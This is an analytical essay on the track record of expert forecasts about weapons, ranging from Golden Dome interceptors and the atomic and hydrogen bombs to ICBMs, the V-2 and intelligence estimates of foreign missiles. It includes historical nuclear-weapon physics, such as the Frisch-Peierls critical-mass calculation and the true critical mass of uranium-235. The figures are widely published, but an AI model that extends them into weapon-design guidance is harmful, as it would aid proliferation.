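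Assumptions about time also explain much of the difference between two recent estimates of how many interceptors are needed. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system like the one Trump ordered would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Its design has 7,800 interceptors in orbit, enough to engage ten missiles at once, whereas the APS figure for ten solid-fuelled missiles is 36,000. Lair and colleagues infer that CBO's design fires interceptors only about 15 seconds after a missile's launch. Using 15 seconds instead of 75 in the rough calculation reduces 36,000 to about 10,000. But responding that fast would require a breakthrough in sensors and leave people no time to decide, so the system might fire at a peaceful space launch.

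Tom Karako, a missile defence expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that CBO had made assumptions about how many interceptors Golden Dome would need and of what types, and that no air defence can protect an entire country all the time. That is a fair objection to treating 40,000 as the minimum for any useful defence, since a more modest mission needs fewer interceptors. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years and says that outside estimators do not understand its design. Outsiders cannot test his objection because the Pentagon refused CBO's requests for briefings, as the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports.

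Other supporters argue from the threat. The Heritage Foundation (2026) quotes the Biden administration's warning that air and missile threats have been evolving much faster since the United States began developing missile defences. CSIS's *Why Golden Dome for America* calls the case for the programme strong but says the administration has largely failed to make it. A strong need is a reason to look for a defence, but it doesn't change how far an interceptor can fly in 90 seconds.

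Cheaper launches have changed the economics of missile defence more than the critics' headline numbers show. Lair and colleagues calculate that the United States would need 27,319 satellites to cover one Chinese field of 110 missile silos, using interceptors that reach 4 kilometres per second and are fired after a 30-second delay. The satellites would cost $118 billion at first, and about a fifth of that each year to replace those that fall out of orbit or fail. Launches account for about 70 per cent of the initial cost, at some $4,200 a kilogram. At the $20 a kilogram that Elon Musk has predicted for his company's Starship rocket, the initial cost would fall to about $36 billion.

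However, this assumes that an interceptor costs $1.3 million, the lowest estimate that Lair and colleagues found and one they consider unlikely. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton has proposed a system of 2,000 interceptors that works out at nearly $12 million each, including development. At that price, 27,319 interceptors would cost about $328 billion, excluding launch. The navy pays almost $30 million for its most advanced existing interceptor, although that includes a large rocket. Cheap launches remove one of the main obstacles of 2003, but they don't reduce the number of interceptors required, and the price of each interceptor is now the biggest uncertainty.

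The opponent can increase that number. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that a missile could finish burning in 100 seconds if it were only 5 per cent heavier. With the 75-second delay used above, an interceptor would then have 25 seconds to reach it. The APS group estimated that one extra missile, costing about $20 million, would force the United States to spend roughly 1,000 times as much on interceptors. If interceptors in orbit became ten times cheaper, the United States would still have to spend roughly 100 times as much as the opponent. The opponent could also shoot at the satellites first. *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome* (Novelly, 2026) reports a Chinese test of a satellite-based weapon.

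The programme has become more modest since 2025. By May 2026 Guetlein was saying that orbital interceptors should be built only if industry could supply them at an affordable price, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors*. In September he said that the priority was to stop an attack by a "rogue" state or a surprise strike on the country's leaders. A first stage, due by 2028, is to connect existing defences, and newer technologies are to follow by 2035. Critics of the original order and officials defending the current plan are therefore discussing different missions.

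Golden Dome's mark is "not yet known", and the tests so far do little to settle the dispute. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests of parts such as spacecraft engines and data links. Flight tests start in 2027, when the companies must show they can send an interceptor to a chosen point in space. That would be real progress on one part of the system, but proving the critics wrong would take the harder step of hitting several fast-burning missiles launched together without notice.

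### Hypersonic missiles

Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound, but so do ordinary long-range warheads, which travel at over 7 kilometres per second. Speed therefore doesn't set the new weapons apart. The boldest claims have been about one type, the glider, which a rocket carries up and releases to manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere.

Cameron Tracy and David Wright published a computer model of hypersonic gliders in 2020. They found that air resistance slows a glider so much that a ballistic missile on a low path can cover an intercontinental distance sooner. The glider also gets hot enough for existing infrared satellites to detect. They concluded that gliders were evolutionary rather than revolutionary. In 2023 the Congressional Budget Office compared hypersonic missiles with ballistic missiles that have manoeuvrable warheads. It estimated that the hypersonic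 missiles would cost about a third more, and found that the ballistic missiles could do many of the same jobs.

In May 2023 a Patriot battery near Kyiv shot down a Kinzhal, a hypersonic missile that Russian officials had described as impossible to intercept. But the Kinzhal is essentially a ballistic missile launched from an aircraft, so shooting one down is only weak evidence that defences can stop hypersonic gliders.

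Gliders have an advantage over GMD because its kill vehicles work only above the atmosphere, and gliders spend most of their flight below that height. The APS group gave two reasons for leaving gliders out of its 2025 study: North Korea had not shown one on a long-range missile, and the simpler threat was already hard enough to stop. If the group is right about balloons, an attacker can get past GMD without a glider.

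## When did reviewers recognise a real breakthrough, and when did they miss one?

The panels that doubted the hafnium bomb, beam weapons and boost-phase defence were mostly right, but anyone who rejected every ambitious weapon would have done just as well on those three. Recognising a weapon that is about to work is a harder test, and experts faced it three times between 1940 and 1954, with the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the intercontinental missile.

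### Six hundred grams of uranium

In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. This isotope makes up about one part in 140 of natural uranium. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons. In a small lump, most of these escape through the surface. Above the critical mass, enough of them split other nuclei for the reaction to multiply, and the lump explodes.

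The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) estimates the critical mass of uranium-235 in only a few steps. It assumes that a nucleus presents a target of 10 barns to a fast neutron (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), so a neutron would travel 2.6 centimetres on average before splitting a nucleus. The critical radius is 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres, and a metal ball of that size weighs about 600 grams.

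The true critical mass is 46 kilograms. Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, traces the mistake to the assumed cross-section of 10 barns, which should have been about 1.2. With that value a neutron travels 17 centimetres, and the 1940 formula gives about 200 kilograms, more than four times too much, partly because it leaves out the collisions that keep neutrons inside the metal. The formula's error therefore offset part of the larger error in the cross-section. The memorandum's estimate of the explosion was much better. Lestone and Rosen (2021), in *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas*, put that estimate at 10 kilotons of TNT, within a factor of about two of the yields of both wartime bombs. They also found that many later copies of the memorandum misprint the energy as a hundred times larger, which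 could badly mislead anyone scoring the forecast from a copy.

The memorandum helped persuade the British government to set up the MAUD Committee, a group of leading physicists. One member, James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, saw that the memorandum's figure of 10 barns conflicted with an American measurement. Merle Tuve had fired neutrons at ordinary uranium with too little energy to split much of the common isotope, so nearly all the splitting had to come from uranium-235. His result of 0.003 barns for the mixture implied about 0.4 barns for uranium-235 alone. James Chadwick suspected this was too low because it was far below the cross-sectional area of the nucleus, about 1.7 barns. He and Frisch started new measurements with the cyclotron at Liverpool.

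By July 1941 the committee's most likely estimate of the critical mass was 9 kilograms, and its pessimistic estimate was 43. Lowering three inputs by between 17 and 30 per cent was enough to produce the higher figure. The pessimistic estimate was almost exactly right, but partly by luck, because the committee used too large a target size for fission and too small a one for other collisions, and these errors partly offset each other.

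The MAUD Committee (1941) reported that an atomic bomb was practicable and likely to be decisive in the war. Its members wrote that they had begun with "more skepticism than belief". That November, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences also concluded that a bomb would work.

| | MAUD, July 1941 | US Academy, November 1941 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical mass | 9 kg likely, 43 kg pessimistic | 2–100 kg | 46 kg |
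| Destructive effect of one bomb, in TNT | 1,800 tons from 11 kg | 30 tons per kg, so 60–3,000 tons | About 15,000 tons at Hiroshima |
| First bombs | End of 1943 | Late 1944 to late 1945 | July and August 1945 |
| Cost | £5 million for the separation plant | $80–130 million in all | About $2 billion for the whole project |

MAUD's date for the bomb was 19 months too early, and both panels underestimated the explosion and the cost. They were still right about the bomb because their conclusion did not depend on precise figures. The Academy's panel noted that the exact amount of uranium, between 2 and 100 kilograms, hardly mattered. A bomber could carry either amount, along with the gun that would fire the two halves together, which MAUD expected to weigh no more than a ton. In the dispute over anti-missile lasers, by contrast, different assumptions about range and coatings changed the time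 needed per missile from one second to 44, which could decide whether the weapon was useful.

Neither panel could ask for a decisive small experiment like the one at Argonne that tested the hafnium claim. MAUD admitted that nobody could test the bomb's main principle on a small scale, because anything below the critical mass would not explode. Physicists could only measure the quantities in the calculation one at a time. James Chadwick told two American visitors that there was a 99 per cent chance of an explosive reaction if somebody could supply pure uranium-235. His estimate separated the physics, which he thought nearly certain, from the industrial problem of making the material.

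### Washington's slower start

President Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium in 1939, and its first report, that November, mentioned an atomic bomb as a possibility. The committee did little to pursue it. It began with $6,000 from the army and navy, according to the official 1945 history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. By November 1941 the government had approved 16 uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total, while one radar laboratory had a budget of several million.

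The American uranium committee never judged a bomb impossible, so its slowness doesn't count as a miss. It was mainly working on a different question, whether ordinary uranium mixed with graphite could sustain a slow chain reaction. The MAUD report noted that most of the American effort was going into producing energy. DARPA's hafnium panel had a similar problem when it studied how to make the metal without asking whether anyone could trigger it. But the uranium committee's question turned out to matter for bombs too, because a slow chain reaction produces plutonium, the explosive in the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

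*Piles of piles* (2020) recounts that by the spring of 1941 Vannevar Bush, who ran the US government's wartime research, was receiving complaints that the Uranium Committee was moving too slowly. At the request of the committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences for an outside review. Its panel reported in May that, with enough support, physicists might achieve a chain reaction within 18 months, and that atomic bombs "can hardly be anticipated before 1945". Enrico Fermi achieved the chain reaction in December 1942, 19 months after the report, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945.

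The May report nevertheless gave Bush little help in deciding about a bomb. It did not estimate a critical mass, and it advised that separating uranium-235 did not need "the urgent emphasis" that ordinary uranium did. A second report in July disappointed Bush, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, but a draft of MAUD's report reached him within days. Briggs had also received MAUD's findings but, according to the Nuclear Museum, had locked them in a safe without showing them to the committee. The physicist Mark Oliphant learned this when he came from Britain to find out why nobody had replied.

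Bush then asked the National Academy of Sciences panel specifically about bombs. Its third report (1941) called a uranium bomb "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". Roosevelt approved the work in January 1942. Even after that approval, the bomb took about 42 months, whereas MAUD had allowed 29 months from its own report, so the delay in Washington does not fully explain why MAUD's date was wrong.

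The British and American reviews were not completely independent, although Smyth describes them as independent since the Academy's panel never saw the MAUD report. The panel's text cites a secret British paper on how much of the uranium would react before the bomb blew apart, and mentions a reported conclusion by the British physicist G. I. Taylor about the blast. Bush had also told the panel's chairman of receiving a communication from Britain about bombs. The panel still used its own judgment. It rejected Taylor's conclusion and assumed that only a tenth of the energy would do damage, which was too low because about half the energy of a nuclear explosion in air goes into the blast.

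One miss occurred inside the Uranium Committee. Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist who later wrote the official history, asked whether magnets could separate uranium-235 on a large scale. Colleagues told him that others had looked into it and considered it impossible. Smyth records that by December 1941 Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley was using magnets to separate one microgram an hour. At that rate, one critical mass would have taken about five million years, so producing it in one year required a rate more than a million times higher. The Oak Ridge plant reached that rate in less than four years, with more than a thousand machines based on Lawrence's method.

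Most of the gaps that the American Physical Society found in beam weapons were smaller than this, yet engineers have not closed them for long-range missile defence. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to whether engineers can close a gap. A factory can close a gap by adding machines and running them for months, but an anti-missile laser has to deliver all its energy to one spot within seconds.

### Better than even odds on the hydrogen bomb

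A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fuse and release far more energy. In October 1949, shortly after the first Soviet atomic test, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to develop a hydrogen bomb urgently. The General Advisory Committee (1949), under Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously declined to endorse an urgent effort. Six members wrote that the weapon "should never be produced", and two others called it "necessarily an evil thing".

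The committee still judged, correctly, that the weapon could probably be built. It gave an imaginative, concentrated effort "a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years". The United States tested a hydrogen device on 1 November 1952, three years after the report. That device was far too heavy for an aircraft to carry, but the Americans tested bombs that aircraft could carry in the spring of 1954, still within the five years.

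The committee had a different design in mind, though. It expected an atomic bomb to ignite a mixture of deuterium and tritium, a heavier and much scarcer form of hydrogen, which would then ignite the remaining deuterium. Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) shows that ten months after the committee's estimate, the laboratory still did not know whether a flame would travel down a cylinder of pure deuterium, or whether any hydrogen bomb was feasible. Early in 1951 Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller worked out how to use the energy of an atomic bomb to compress the fuel before it burned, and the 1952 device used their idea.

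The committee may have been lucky, but its wording suggests otherwise. It refused to give a probability for "any given model" and instead estimated the chance that a strong team would find some design that worked. That left room for a design nobody had thought of. The Academy's panel had been right in a similar way that uranium could be separated. It named centrifuges and porous barriers as adequate methods, but Lawrence's magnets supplied the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

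One success cannot show that Oppenheimer's committee judged the odds well, since "better than even" covers everything from 51 to 99 per cent. But people who disagreed about building the hydrogen bomb gave much the same odds. Lewis Strauss's *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) urged the president to develop it at the highest priority and put its chance of success at better than 50-50. Technical premises in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* also give better than even odds and add a probable minimum of three years, which was almost exactly the time needed. Strauss's estimate is good evidence against critics' later suspicion that the committee exaggerated the technical problems because its members hated the weapon.

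The committee's worst technical mistake was about smaller hydrogen bombs. It pictured a weapon hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb and saw "no chance" that smaller versions could compete economically with ordinary atomic bombs. Within five years, smaller hydrogen bombs had become the main reason to build intercontinental missiles.

### A lighter warhead and an easier target

In December 1945 Bush told a Senate committee that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket was impossible and would remain so for many years, and that Americans should leave it out of their thinking. Germany's V-2, the best rocket of the war, had flown about 200 miles. Bush repeated his doubts in his 1949 book *Modern Arms and Free Men*, citing the missile's cost and poor accuracy. The first American intercontinental missile, the Atlas, entered service in September 1959. Bush had named no year, so his forecast was arguably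 not a clear miss, but it is close enough to count as one because he advised Americans to ignore a weapon that arrived 14 years later.

Bush's objections made sense for a missile with an atomic warhead. Atomic bombs were scarce, and so heavy that a rocket would have needed enormous thrust to carry one across an ocean. They were destructive over only a mile or two, so the rocket would also have needed extremely accurate guidance.

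The hydrogen bomb reduced the accuracy a missile needed. The 1949 advisers estimated that a weapon with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb would devastate 20 to 100 times the area. The radius of damage grows with the square root of the area, so a missile could miss by about 4.5 to 10 times as far and still destroy its target.

In 1953 the mathematician John von Neumann became chairman of the Teapot committee, an Air Force committee on strategic missiles. It considered what lighter hydrogen bombs would mean for missiles, according to Force India's *Against All Odds*. Its report of February 1954 recommended relaxing the Atlas's permitted error from about 1,500 feet to two or three nautical miles. Over a flight of 5,500 nautical miles, this raised the permitted error roughly tenfold, from one part in 22,000 to about one part in 2,000, and so brought the guidance requirement closer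 to being met before any improvement in gyroscopes.

A lighter warhead also reduced the thrust required, because a rocket's launch weight is roughly proportional to its payload if the fuel and construction stay the same. Convair, which designed the Atlas, had planned five engines, but the final version had three. Rocket engines and guidance were improving at the same time, so the missile was becoming easier to build even as its requirements fell.

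The committee expected that a crash programme could put a missile into service by about 1960, and the Atlas arrived slightly early. Gainor (2011), in *United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, credits small, powerful hydrogen warheads with persuading experts to back the Atlas. Air & Space Forces Magazine claimed that the missile needed only good engineering and very little new research. That is easier to claim after a success, and the magazine is close to the Air Force, but the claim fits the committee's own finding that problems such as accuracy, warhead weight and re-entry were manageable.

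Von Neumann's committee helped make its own forecast come true. In February 1955 a White House panel under James Killian recommended that the government give the Atlas missile its highest priority, according to a passage reproduced by the Air Force Historical Foundation. Without such support, Atlas would probably have arrived later. But money alone could not have made it work, so its success still supports the committee's judgement that it was feasible.

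The comparison is also a little unfair to Bush, who did not have von Neumann's information. Nobody had built a hydrogen bomb in 1949. Even von Neumann's committee reported a few weeks before the American tests of lighter bombs in 1954, so it relied partly on a forecast. Bush's avoidable mistake was to treat the warhead's weight and power as fixed. He could have told the senators that the missile was impractical unless bombs became much lighter or more powerful, and that they should reconsider it if that happened.

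The Air Force had already sponsored a review that gave outside scientists enough time and tried to tie their findings to what it could use. In 1945, after about a year's work, the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán and 33 academic colleagues produced *Toward New Horizons*, a 14-volume study of the future of air power. Gorn (1988), in *Harnessing the Genie*, found that later Air Force forecasts relied less and less on independent scientists. Gorn credits the study's lasting influence to its warm reception at Air Force headquarters and to von Kármán's reputation, but that influence does not show how many of its predictions came true.

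Requirements can also rise, as they do for missile defence when the attacker adds countermeasures. Reviewers of missile defence therefore had less reason to expect the requirement to fall than von Neumann had in 1954, when the Soviet Union had no defence against an intercontinental missile and could do little to make his task harder. The requirement did fall for laser weapons like Israel's Iron Beam, but only because their builders chose an easier mission.

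### The nuclear aircraft and GPS

The Air Force also wanted a nuclear-powered bomber that could stay in the air for days. In 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission gathered scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a study called the Lexington Project. They concluded that such an aircraft was feasible but would take about 15 years and cost more than $1 billion.

President Kennedy cancelled the nuclear aircraft programme in March 1961. It had cost about $1 billion, and no aircraft had flown on nuclear power. The reactor needed heavy shielding to protect the crew, and an aircraft can carry little extra weight. The period covered by the Lexington estimate had two years left, so strictly the estimate should be marked "not yet known". But Kennedy told Congress that a militarily useful aircraft was still a remote prospect, so the estimate was much more likely to be a false alarm than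 a correct yes.

The mission had also become less important. Missiles could reach the Soviet Union in half an hour, and mid-air refuelling let ordinary bombers fly much farther. Even if the engineers had met the 1948 timetable, their aircraft would have entered service four years after the Atlas. The Lexington scientists estimated how long the aircraft would take to build, but not whether anyone would still need it by then.

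In 1977, GAO complained that nobody had formally established a need for GPS. The complaint was accurate, yet the first satellite went up the following year, the full system was ready in 1995, and the armed forces came to depend on it.

A reviewer who relied on documented need would therefore have preferred the nuclear bomber, which the Air Force badly wanted, to GPS. Two cases chosen for their contrast can't show that this test usually fails, and without it reviewers would have less reason to reject technologies nobody has asked for. GAO might have done better to ask what soldiers, pilots and sailors would do differently if they always knew their position to within a few metres. A small trial with a few satellites could then have tested some of the answers before the Pentagon paid for the full system.

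### What made the difference

The MAUD physicists started from a calculation that was wrong by a factor of 77, but they could find the mistake because the memorandum showed its inputs. James Chadwick could tell from one published measurement that something was wrong. Bush gave the Senate an opinion without a calculation, so nobody could rework the answer for a lighter warhead. The colleagues who told Smyth that magnetic separation was impossible also gave him nothing to check.

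Verdicts that included a date or a probability were easier to score, but they were not always right. The Lexington scientists gave a date and a cost, and their verdict looks like a false alarm. MAUD's date was less accurate than the one from the Academy's first panel, even though that panel had said much less about how a bomb would work.

Attention to changing requirements best explains the difference between Bush and von Neumann, but this explanation is also the most open to hindsight bias. In 1949 the missile's prospects could have depended on a better gyroscope, a cheaper engine or a lighter bomb, and nobody could be sure which would come first. Reviewers can deal with this uncertainty by using a table to show how the verdict would change with each assumption, as Carter did for laser satellites in 1984. A similar table for the missile in 1949 could have included a warhead with a hundred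 times the energy, which would have given readers a reason to follow the hydrogen bomb programme.

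## How well have experts judged what an adversary could do?

Von Neumann's committee was judging a missile that Americans would build, so its members could question the engineers and ask for test results. Analysts who judge a foreign weapon have to work from satellite photographs, intercepted signals and the occasional defector. The people building the weapon are also trying to mislead them, and their government may hide a strong programme or boast about a weak one. The analysts also have to predict a political decision as well as an engineering result, because a country able to build a missile may never order one.

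Reviewers also have a reason to lean towards alarm when they judge an enemy's weapons. Overlooking a new weapon may leave a city undefended, whereas wrongly approving a railgun for their own government wastes some of its money.

### The V-2

By the spring of 1943 British intelligence had several reports of a long-range rocket at Peenemünde, a German research station on the Baltic coast. Aerial photographs from that June showed objects that looked like one. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, suspected a hoax meant to distract from something else, perhaps a pilotless aircraft. R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, told ministers on 29 June that the rocket was real. He argued that a hoax made little sense because it would attract bombers to a plainly genuine research station.

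Cherwell had engineering reasons for his doubts. British rockets burned cordite, a solid propellant, and he assumed that a German one would too. Solid fuel burns at high pressure inside its case, so the case has to be strong and heavy. The extra weight reduces the rocket's speed, because the speed a rocket gains is proportional to the natural logarithm of the ratio of its launch weight to its weight once the fuel has gone.

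Cherwell's reasoning was good, but it applied to a rocket the Germans were not building. The V-2 burned alcohol and liquid oxygen, which made up about 8.8 of its 12.8 tons. The speed a rocket gains is proportional to the logarithm of its launch weight divided by its weight without fuel. For the V-2, that ratio was 3.2 and its logarithm 1.16. If a steel case had reduced the fuel to half the launch weight, the ratio would have been 2 and the logarithm 0.69. With an equally energetic fuel, the rocket would have gained about 40 per cent less speed. Range rises roughly with the square of speed, so it would have flown about 70 miles instead of 200, and could not have covered the 90 or so miles from Calais to London.

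Some of those who believed in the rocket also assumed that it would burn cordite. A cordite rocket with the necessary range would have to be enormous, and in 1943 some estimates of its warhead reached ten tons. The real warhead weighed about one ton, as Jones reported in August 1944 after engineers had examined wreckage from a test rocket that had crashed in Sweden. The first V-2 hit London on 8 September. More than 1,000 reached Britain and killed about 2,700 people, or between two and three per rocket.

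Cherwell's verdict was wrong, and warnings of a ten-ton warhead overstated its size about tenfold. In his defence, the pilotless aircraft was also real. The V-1 began hitting London in June 1944. It carried a warhead about as large as the V-2's and cost a small fraction as much.

### A beam weapon that was a rocket engine

In May 1977 American newspapers reported that the Soviet Union was developing a particle beam to destroy missiles. The claim came from Major General George Keegan, who had recently retired as head of US Air Force intelligence. According to The New York Times (1977), most of the testing was supposed to take place at a research centre about 35 miles south of Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. Keegan's analysts had watched the site for years and thought large steel spheres there would contain nuclear explosions to power the beam. The CIA and its nuclear intelligence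 board had already rejected his conclusion.

According to a magazine report from the time, which the agency filed as *Article on Soviet Beam Weapons*, officials largely accepted that Soviet scientists were developing high-energy components that "could be used" in a beam weapon. But they differed greatly over whether anyone was building one.

Outsiders waited 15 years to learn that Keegan's claim was a false alarm. The Federation of American Scientists reports that a tour of Semipalatinsk in September 1992 showed that the activity that had looked like work on a beam weapon was part of a Soviet programme for nuclear-powered rockets. There was already some reason to doubt the claim on physical grounds, because a charged beam bends in the Earth's magnetic field and is hard to keep together in air.

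In 1976, George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let outside experts write a rival to the agency's annual estimate of Soviet strategic forces. The best-known group in this "Team B" exercise, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, rightly complained that the agency had underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy in the 1960s. But the group then overestimated Soviet forces. It expected about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and there turned out to be fewer than half as many.

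Team B's treatment of submarines was worse. It found no sign that the Soviet Union had deployed a way to detect submarines without using sound, and suggested that the Soviet Union might therefore have deployed one already. Analysts are at least slightly more likely to find no evidence of a system when none exists, so finding none should have made Team B think one was less likely, not more. At most, Team B could have claimed that finding no evidence means little if the opponent is good at hiding things.

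### Fifteen years or five?

In November 1995 the US intelligence agencies completed a joint estimate of which countries might acquire missiles able to hit North America. The CIA released a censored text in 2024. The first key judgement in CIA's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995) is that no country apart from the declared nuclear powers would acquire a ballistic missile able to threaten Canada or the 48 contiguous states within 15 years. Later in the text, the analysts allowed that North Korea might have a missile with a range of 8,000 to 10,000 kilometres by 2010 if its programme was more aggressive than they thought likely and progressed faster than they thought possible.

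At a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing, the chairman said that some in the Clinton administration had used the estimate to argue for putting off missile defence. Some critics alleged political interference. In *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), GAO, Congress's auditor, objected mainly to the certainty of the key judgement. Its wording implied a probability of 100 per cent, although the estimate also referred to "substantial uncertainties". GAO also found that the estimate presented debatable assumptions as findings, such as that no country would sell an intercontinental missile and that a new one would need about five years of flight tests. A 1993 estimate had been more careful, giving one event a 10 to 30 per cent chance.

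Congress also ordered an outside review, led by Robert Gates, a former CIA director. The panel's report, CIA's *NIE 95-19* (1996), found no political interference and concluded that the technical case was stronger than the analysts had made it look. China had taken more than 20 years to develop one of its intercontinental missiles, and India more than 15 to develop a satellite launcher, both with much greater resources than North Korea had. Any country that meant to hit the United States would also have to test its missile in flight, where American sensors could see it.

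But Gates's panel thought that leaving Alaska and Hawaii out of the main judgement was "foolish from every possible perspective". It also criticised the analysts for neglecting motives, because a crude terror weapon needs much less engineering than an accurate military one. The analysts treated motives inconsistently. They hardly considered why North Korea might want an intercontinental missile, because they thought it was technically out of reach. But they accepted that a hostile country could fire cruise missiles from a ship, and dismissed that threat because they saw no good reason for anyone to do it. The panel recommended a permanent "red team" to take the opponent's side and look for approaches the analysts had missed.

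The Heritage Foundation, in *The Rumsfeld Commission Corrects Faulty Assessment*, suggested that the Clinton administration had framed the question to get a reassuring answer. The Gates panel's findings do not support this. The requests came from the Pentagon's missile defence office and Space Command, which had little to gain from reassurance, and both asked for something broader than the analysts delivered. The scope narrowed as the analysts changed the title and rushed the final draft. They still ended up answering a narrower question than most readers had in mind.

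Congress then created the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, led by the former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld. Its nine members included Richard Garwin, the physicist who had listed ways to defeat McNamara's barrier, and General Larry Welch, whose panel criticised the missile defence programme in 1998. In July of that year, the commission unanimously reported that North Korea and Iran would be able to "inflict major destruction" on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and that Iraq would be able to do so within ten. It added that the United States might not know of the decision for several of those years.

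The commissioners reached a different answer partly because they asked what a programme still lacked and whether the country could make, buy or steal it, rather than how far the programme had come. The 1995 analysts had called foreign help a "wild card", but the commissioners treated it as a fact. They also doubted that new missile powers would run long series of tests, as the United States and the Soviet Union had. North Korea, for example, had deployed the No Dong missile, which could fly 1,300 kilometres, after what seemed to be a single successful test. The commissioners found that assessments limited to what was firmly known had lagged two to eight years behind the real programmes.

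On 31 August 1998, less than seven weeks after the report, North Korea launched a Taepo Dong-1 rocket over Japan. The rocket had a third stage that US intelligence had not known about. The satellite it carried failed to reach orbit, but the launch made the commission look prescient.

### What North Korea, Iran and Iraq did

The main judgement of the 1995 forecast, which ran to November 2010, was right. North Korea first put a satellite into orbit two years later, and in July 2017 it tested the Hwasong-14, its first missile with the range to reach the American mainland. The analysts were too pessimistic about the less powerful Taepo Dong-2 missile, which they thought might threaten parts of Alaska. Their estimates of the earliest date it could be operational ranged from 2000 to 2005, but it failed on its first flight in July 2006.

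The Rumsfeld Commission's verdict is harder to judge. Thielmann (2003), in *Rumsfeld Reprise?*, called it "spectacularly wrong" because five years had passed without any of the new missile states testing an intercontinental missile. Thielmann was not neutral, since he had worked in the State Department's intelligence bureau, which had publicly dissented from the more alarming forecasts, but he had the facts right. But Garwin (1998) had already written in *What we did* that the commission had assessed what these countries were able to do, without predicting that they would do it. He considered its differences with the 1995 estimate "more apparent than real".

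Garwin's reading fits the sentence about five years, but the rest of the summary suggested that the five years had already begun. It said that North Korea and Iran each placed a high priority on threatening American territory and were "even now" pursuing missiles to do it.

| Verdict | North Korea | Iran | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 estimate: no missile able to reach the mainland by 2010 | Right no | Right no | Right no |
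| Rumsfeld Commission, read as a forecast from 1998 | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm |
| Rumsfeld Commission, read as what would follow a decision | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known |

Outsiders do not know when North Korea's leaders decided to build an intercontinental missile, so anyone can make the commission's estimate in the last row look right by choosing a suitable starting date. North Korea paraded what looked like a new intercontinental missile in April 2012 and tested one five years later. If its leaders decided around 2012, the estimate was excellent, but if they decided in the 1990s, it was wrong by more than a decade.

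Iran may never have decided to build an intercontinental missile. In 2026 members of its parliament were still demanding that the supreme leader order one, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian officials demand Khamenei order ICBM development*. That March, Iran reportedly fired two missiles towards the military base on Diego Garcia, nearly 4,000 kilometres away, though Iran denied it. One failed and defenders shot down the other. Markus Schiller, a rocket expert at the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, thought they were most likely a known type of missile carrying a very light warhead. An intercontinental missile has a range of more than 5,500 kilometres, and one fired from Iran would need a range of about 10,000 kilometres to reach the American mainland.

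The commission's ten-year estimate for Iraq assumed that the United Nations would first lift its controls. Those controls were still in place when the United States invaded in 2003, and inspectors who searched the country afterwards found no intercontinental missile. The invasion also makes the 1995 estimate's success on Iraq less informative, because it removed the Iraqi government halfway through the forecast period.

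The commission was right about some things that the table leaves out. The hidden third stage in 1998 supported its warning about surprise. The 1995 analysts assumed five years of testing, but North Korea declared its nuclear force complete in November 2017 after a single flight of the larger Hwasong-15. Their assumption was a poor guide to when North Korea would claim a working weapon, though their date was still more accurate than the commission's.

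### "Could" and "will"

Suppose a determined North Korean effort starting in the 1990s had an 80 per cent chance of producing an intercontinental missile within five years, and there was a 20 per cent chance that the government would make such an effort in time to finish by 2010. The chance of a missile by 2010 would then be 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 per cent. With these invented numbers, the commission could truthfully write that North Korea could have a missile within five years of deciding to build one, and the intelligence analysts could write that it would not have one by 2010 and expect to be right about five times in six.

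Neither statement includes the 16 per cent figure, which a government would need. At those odds, preparing early is worthwhile if it would prevent the damage and a miss would be more than about five times as harmful as a false alarm. The same comparison matters for dangerous AI capabilities. The 1995 analysts did separate ability from intention for friendly countries. They wrote that India, Israel and Japan could develop intercontinental missiles in as little as five years but were unlikely to pay for them. They could have done the same for North Korea and given separate odds for ability and intention.

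After the Rumsfeld report, the agencies gave more weight to what adversaries could do. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999) describes what each country could test as well as what it was likely to test. It notes that some analysts thought the prominence of "could" lent too much credence to implausible developments. The agencies also began to date a threat from a missile's first flight test instead of its deployment, which they said made the date a few years earlier. North Korea's behaviour in 2017 partly justifies that change. But the change would have made the threat appear to grow between the 1995 and 1999 estimates even if no foreign missile programme had advanced.

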